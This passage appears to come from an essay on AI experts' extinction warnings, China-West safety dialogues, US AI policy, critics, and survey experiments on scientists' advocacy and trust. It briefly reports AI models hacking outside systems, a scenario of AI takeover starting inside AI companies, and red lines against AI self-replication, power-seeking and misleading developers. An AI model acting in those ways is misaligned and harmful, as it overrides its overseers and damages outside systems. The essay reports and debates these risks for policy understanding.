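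Christiano gave a probability and a date, unlike most of the nuclear forecasters, but his prediction will still be hard to test. Someone who starts out thinking a 50 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk equally likely should, after three years without a takeover, favour the lower figure by only about two to one. If governments slow AI development, his forecast for development at full speed will not be tested at all.

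Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because thieves could copy the improvements and an adversary could then race ahead. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly a year, and admitted that few people shared his view. He sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. His change of mind makes it harder to dismiss him as a habitual alarmist, though it does not show that his new estimate is right. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction seemed "not unreasonable".

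### Scientists' talks between China and the West

A small group of Chinese and Western scientists has met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers are Bengio, Russell and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. After their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants said that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War and that AI required it again. They agreed that no AI system should:

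- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The group met in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Hinton attended the Shanghai meeting, where participants asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and asked governments to agree on red lines they could verify.

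As at Pugwash, only one side can safely criticise its own government, because the Chinese scientists depend on state universities and institutes. The meetings can also help China present itself as the responsible power. The Shanghai meeting came just before a conference at which Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. If American companies are ahead, a shared call for restraint may also hold them back more than Chinese ones.

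The red lines would also bind Chinese developers, and Western scientists had proposed similar limits at home. Historians learned what Moscow told its Pugwash delegates only when Soviet archives opened, and outsiders likewise cannot yet know how much freedom the Chinese participants have.

The clearest agreement between the American and Chinese governments came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had discussed military AI since 2019 in a separate series of unofficial talks run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. These talks may have made the agreement easier to reach, but both governments already had good reasons not to hand that decision to a machine.

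### What governments did

The best evidence that a warning influenced policy comes from Britain. On 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech announcing a government institute to test AI systems. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates working inside government with helping to shape President Biden's executive order on AI that month and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump cancelled the order in 2025, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law.

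Trump's policy changed in June 2026, when he signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that this amounted to licensing, although the order ruled licensing out.

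On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Trump called it "morally binding". In December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, accepted the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to check compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

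The signers of the 2023 pause letter had asked for outside auditing, but that does not prove they influenced the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as a response to a series of AI safety failures. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These failures probably did more than the open letters to bring about the accord, though the experts may have helped by making audits a familiar remedy that officials could adopt quickly.

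The experts are more directly connected to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. The act would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

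Seven months earlier, Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the meeting. Sanders also cited experts' and executives' doubts as a reason for the bill. He said it would be irresponsible to let industry leaders continue if they "acknowledge they are losing control", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill has not become law, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on the danger, did not endorse it. The same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, which left little hope for the red lines agreement that scientists wanted by the end of the year.

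### The experts on the other side

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would build safe objectives into future systems. Hinton agrees that intelligence and motives are separate, but he and Christiano doubt that anyone knows how to give an AI system the right motives. Timnit Gebru and other critics objected to the pause letter because, they said, talk of hypothetical dangers distracted people from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

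Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a more moderate case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can rely on AI. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

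Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Better-protected computer networks, for example, would limit the damage from attacks by hostile AI systems or human criminals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they warned that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those organisations' security.

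The strongest point Kapoor and his colleagues make is that an impressive test result does not immediately give AI control over anything important. But Christiano's scenario could begin inside the AI companies, which already let AI agents write software and do research, even if hospitals and governments had not adopted AI. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI system could gain power faster than people could notice and stop it. Unlike the founders of the Marshall Institute, Kapoor and his colleagues propose their own safeguards, and officials could adopt many of these without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

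### Should experts build a mass movement?

In September 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular campaign would do more harm than good. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could measure their success by road deaths. Nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk that way, so Leicht expected a movement to drift towards more popular complaints about jobs or technology companies.

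He also feared organised campaigning would make real public concern look manufactured. Ninety-nine senators had recently voted against blocking state AI laws, and he believed they did so because they thought the opposition was genuine. And he thought protesters' mistakes would damage the credibility of experts who had nothing to do with them.

Supporters of a movement reply that private persuasion has not worked. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would regulate AI anyway, and that organised groups would decide what the laws contained. Extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in one 2025 poll, so he and others want to begin with jobs, surveillance and children. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) drew endorsements from groups including a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a Christian organisation, the Future of Life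 Institute and the protest group PauseAI.

Some later events support Leicht's view. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, within weeks of hiring him, after recordings emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol bomb attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had reportedly posted on PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

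The earlier campaigns give both sides some support. In 1946 the scientists needed trade unions and women's organisations to win civilian control of atomic energy, but those allies shared one demand that Congress could meet with a single law. The Nuclear Freeze campaign got politicians' attention and then lost control of its proposal. A ban on superintelligence is as simple as the Freeze and has the same weakness, because its effect depends on how superintelligence is defined. In November 2026 the magazine *Reason* argued that Sanders's bill would criminalise existing AI.

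### Lessons from 1945

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2022), Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis use the atomic scientists as a warning to anyone who hopes to influence policy through expertise. In 1944, a month after Niels Bohr had an encouraging meeting with Roosevelt, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to keep the bomb project hidden and have Bohr watched. Burja and Lerangis conclude that prestige, access, knowledge and good arguments are not enough, and that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker".

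Access does not guarantee influence, but the stronger version of this claim goes too far, because scientists have sometimes influenced policy. They helped to defeat the May-Johnson bill without holding office. In 1939, when Roosevelt had reason to fear a German bomb, Szilard used Einstein's prestige to interest him in atomic research. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments restricted those gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when industry was already developing substitutes. Experts seem to succeed more often when officials can follow their advice without giving up too much.

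AI researchers have also acted on the advice to become decision-makers. Several left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they were worried about safety. They can decide what Anthropic builds, but they cannot stop its rivals, and co-founder Kaplan signed a statement saying that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

In 1945 the US government owned the whole American bomb programme, so Congress could settle by law who would run it. Private companies now build the most powerful AI in the United States, and China has its own developers. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that Washington can still stop an American company quickly, though it cannot do the same to a Chinese one.

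Many AI experts also work for the companies they warn about, or own shares in them. The atomic scientists faced accusations of disloyalty, whereas AI researchers face suspicions that they are advertising their products or seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while it sought a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Employees are more convincing when they call for a slowdown that could reduce the value of their own shares. Employees may also know more than they are free to publish. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns, and asked companies to protect people who raise them.

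Hiroshima proved that the atomic bomb worked, but no disaster has yet settled the argument about AI. The incidents of 2026 gave researchers concrete examples, but people can reasonably see them as security failures that companies will learn to prevent. Physicists who disagreed about policy in 1945 agreed about what a bomb would do to a city, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the catastrophe some of them warn about can happen at all. A politician who wants to ignore the warning can therefore easily find a distinguished scientist who rejects it.

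AI may also be harder to control for a practical reason. Franck's group could propose controls on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. Governments could similarly try to track the specialised chips used to train AI. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and a thief can copy an algorithm without removing any physical material that inspectors could count.

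## Surveys and experiments on advocacy and trust in scientists

Researchers have tried to measure how much public trust scientists lose by speaking out. They use experiments because the history of earlier campaigns cannot show what people would have thought of Linus Pauling or Carl Sagan if they had kept quiet. In a typical experiment, several hundred or several thousand people read a description of a scientist, and are randomly assigned to versions that differ in what the scientist says or does. Most of these experiments concern climate scientists and American readers. The results depend largely on whether the scientist states a finding, recommends a policy, backs a candidate or joins a protest.

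### What people say they want

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). In most countries, most people trusted scientists and thought they should engage more in society and policymaking. According to *Is there global trust in science?*, 83 per cent wanted scientists to engage more with the public, but only 52 per cent wanted them more involved in policymaking.

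Americans are divided by party over whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 51 per cent of Americans said they should, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans in favour. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier survey by Cologna and others, in which 74 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. The 23-point gap between the two American results suggests that the answer depends heavily on the wording and the sample.

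People may also approve of scientists speaking out in general but distrust one who recommends something they oppose. Only an experiment can measure how much trust a scientist loses by making a particular statement.

### Stating a finding and recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia asked more than 1,200 American adults to read about a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Each person saw his biography and a single Facebook post, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, the post reflected one of six levels of advocacy, from a plain finding to a demand for a specific policy.

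Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he called for lower carbon dioxide emissions, but it fell when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group stayed the same whatever he said. One possible reason is that readers expect a climate scientist to want lower emissions but not to promote nuclear power. A 2012 experiment supports this explanation. In it, a persuasive tone reduced trust only when it did not match what readers expected of the scientist. But nuclear power is also more controversial, and Kotcher's experiment could not show whether surprise or controversy lowered Wilson's credibility.

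When the results came out in 2017, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017). One post by an unknown man is also much milder advocacy than Sagan's years of television appearances.

Thürmer and colleagues describe another experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation. Together with the nuclear result, this suggests that readers respond more to the policy than to the act of recommending one.

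In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues ran a similar test on 996 Dutch adults, using an article in which a fictional professor discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he gave only facts. In the other he told everyone to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him slightly more credible, mostly because he seemed more caring. Judging from the reported significance level, the gain was about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

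Advocacy may not have caused that gain, because the second version was also more personal and showed the professor following his own advice. Few people object to gardens, and readers of both versions already rated him above five out of seven, which left little room for improvement. His appeal also did not make people with tiled gardens more inclined to change them.

Different parts of a scientist's credibility can also change independently. In the German and American study by Cologna and others, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. A scientist who recommends nothing can still lose trust. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, cite research in which describing the risks of marijuana affected a scientist's credibility, depending on the reader's politics, while describing the risks of climate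 change did not. Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* found that scientists who openly state their values may lose credibility too, although the effect depended partly on whether readers shared those values.

### Backing a candidate

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told some of his 4,260 American participants about the endorsement and the editors' reasons for it. The others read about the journal's new visual design.

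Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. If the answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 would move an average rating down to about the 20th percentile. Biden supporters' ratings on the same two qualities rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance. Zhang reports these figures in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*.

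He also tested behaviour by offering participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1 per cent of those who had not heard about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9 per cent of those who had. This is stronger evidence than a rating because people passed up information that might have protected their health.

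Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, by Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, calls that drop "considerably smaller". The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of Biden or Trump. But Zhang ran the experiment in July and August 2021, about nine months after the election, when few people were still making up their minds. It is therefore better evidence of whether the endorsement reduced trust than of whether it won votes.

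Individual scientists also lose credibility when they appear partisan. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, in *Politicized scientists*, examined the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found that many expressed political views. They then asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political leanings. The politically neutral academics seemed most credible, and stronger posts reduced credibility more. The University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics’ credibility, new study finds* describes a first round in which 1,700 people also said how willing they were to read an opinion piece by each academic.

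Some advocacy falls between recommending a policy and backing a candidate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2004 statement on scientific integrity, for example, attacked George W. Bush's administration in an election year without endorsing his opponent. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would react to such a statement as they do to a policy recommendation or as they do to an endorsement.

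### Joining a protest

Thürmer and colleagues ran two experiments on protest. In July 2024, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave interviews and wrote for the public. Readers rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of seven and the communicator's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also found the activist slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both about equally.

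In September 2025, researchers told 636 Americans about a scientist whom police had arrested for helping to block a railway, and about another who taught and did research. The differences were much larger.

| Rating | Arrested scientist | Other scientist | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
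| Trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Reader's intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

The descriptions probably exaggerated how much activism lowered a scientist's ratings. In the first experiment, the communicator called himself "a neutral expert", while the activist said he saw no strong divide between his research and his activism. In the second, the scientist who did not protest was described as someone who "provides evidence-based information" to anyone who asks. Participants were therefore comparing an activist with someone presented as neutral or helpful. Each participant also rated both scientists, which made the contrast easy to see. Even so, the arrested scientist's ratings were well above the middle of each scale.

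Dablander and colleagues found no such loss in October 2024, when they showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or took part in it, while others mentioned no such scientist. The data were 38 times more likely if Fraser's involvement had no effect on trust in environmental scientists than if it had one (a Bayes factor of 38).

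The evidence about Fraser himself was weak, with a Bayes factor of less than two. The experiment compared only Fraser endorsing the protest with Fraser joining it, so it could not show whether readers would have trusted him more if he had done neither. Thürmer and colleagues did include that comparison.

The two teams reached different conclusions about trust in the wider field, a question on which both had a suitable comparison. The most likely reason is that Thürmer's participants paid more attention to the activist. They had just rated him on more than a dozen qualities when they answered questions about his field. Only 29 per cent of Dablander's participants whose article mentioned Fraser referred to a scientist's involvement when they summarised the article. People who skim a news story probably react more like Dablander's participants, while those who follow a famous activist probably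 react more like Thürmer's.

Protest also did little to persuade people. Dablander and colleagues had expected Fraser's involvement to reduce support for drilling, but the data were 44 times more likely if it made no difference. A 2024 experiment by Friedman, however, found that a scientist's arrest made students more worried about climate change without reducing his credibility, though these students leaned left and already supported environmental action.

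### The reaction of political opponents

An average can hide a large loss of trust among the people an advocate most needs to persuade. If Zhang's sample had contained equal numbers of Trump and Biden supporters, *Nature*'s average rating for being well informed would have fallen by about 0.37 standard deviations, and the entire drop would have come from Trump supporters.

| Study | What the scientist or journal did | Average effect on trust | Effect on likely opponents |
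|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Recommended climate policies | None, except a loss over nuclear power | No clear difference by party |
| van Sebille and colleagues | Urged people to replace garden tiles | Small gain | Slight loss among people least concerned about climate change |
| Zhang | Endorsed Biden | Loss | Large loss among Trump supporters |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Blocked a railway | Moderate loss | Larger loss on the right |
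| Dablander and colleagues | Endorsed or joined a protest | None for environmental scientists in general | No clear difference by party |

In Thürmer's second experiment, people who did not consider themselves activists rated the arrested scientist's findings 1.81 points lower than the other scientist's, while self-described activists rated them 0.78 points lower. Only the non-activists lost trust in the arrested scientist's field.

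Surveys taken just before and after a real protest, the March for Science rallies of 2017, found a similar pattern. Liberals came to view scientists more favourably and conservatives less so. The marchers said they were defending science, but many people saw the march as a protest against President Trump, who had taken office three months earlier. Everyone surveyed lived through the same weeks, so other events could have caused the changes.

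Dablander and colleagues found no sign that protest widened the gap between the parties. But the gap was already very large, and a reader's party predicted trust in environmental scientists far better than anything Fraser did.

The American pattern may not hold elsewhere. Americans who trust science are much more likely to want scientists to engage in public debate, but in the 68-country survey this link was weaker in some other countries and reversed in a few. Dablander and colleagues cite a multinational study in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some countries and did not lower it in any.

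*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a 2026 review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, found no consistent evidence that climate advocacy strengthens or weakens scientists' credibility. Any effects researchers did find were usually modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. This should reassure a scientist who recommends a climate policy, but not a journal considering endorsing a candidate.

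### Officials, colleagues and the size of the audience

Almost all participants in these experiments were members of the public. Officials who depend on scientists' advice may care less about whether those scientists protest than about whether they keep confidences or embarrass the government. The 135 journalists in Alabrese's study came closest to a professional audience, since journalists help decide which scientists the public hears from.

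Scientists have different reasons than the public to worry about a colleague's advocacy. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that only other scientists can properly judge whether someone's research is objective. Advocates could therefore keep the public's trust but lose the confidence of the scientists who review their papers. Joseph Rotblat's survey of British scientists measured whether they approved of Pugwash, not whether they trusted the colleagues who attended.

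Working quietly with government can also reduce public trust. In *They never appear on TV and if they have*, a study of how South Africans and Germans see well-known scientists, one respondent distrusted such scientists because "they usually push government agendas". Others suspected scientists of hiding the truth for political reasons. These were written answers to an open question, so they do not show how common the suspicion is.

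An experiment that lasts a few minutes also cannot show what years of advocacy do. A small loss of trust might fade within days or grow each time people see scientists in a political dispute. Pielke argues in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that partisan advocacy by institutions has reduced confidence among independents as well as conservatives. Trust in scientists fell in the United States after the first months of the pandemic, but people had other reasons to lose it, including school closures and changing health advice. To separate these causes, researchers would need to question the same people for years and record which advocates they had heard of.

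The experiments also do not account for reach, the main reason for speaking out. They give the quiet scientist and the protester the same number of readers, but hardly anyone outside a university hears about a lecture series. Suppose a scientist's influence equals the size of his audience multiplied by how much it believes him. On Thürmer's figures for the credibility of findings, the arrested scientist would need only 21 per cent more readers to make up for his lower rating, and news of an arrest could easily bring him many times more. This calculation overstates protesters' influence, because Dablander's readers heard about the protest and did not change their minds about drilling. But protesters may be trying to put a subject in the news or press a company to act, and neither requires the public to like them.

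The results may not apply to other kinds of expert. Dablander and colleagues caution that people judge different types of scientist differently. For example, none of the experiments described here tested how much credibility AI researchers lose by working for the companies they warn about.
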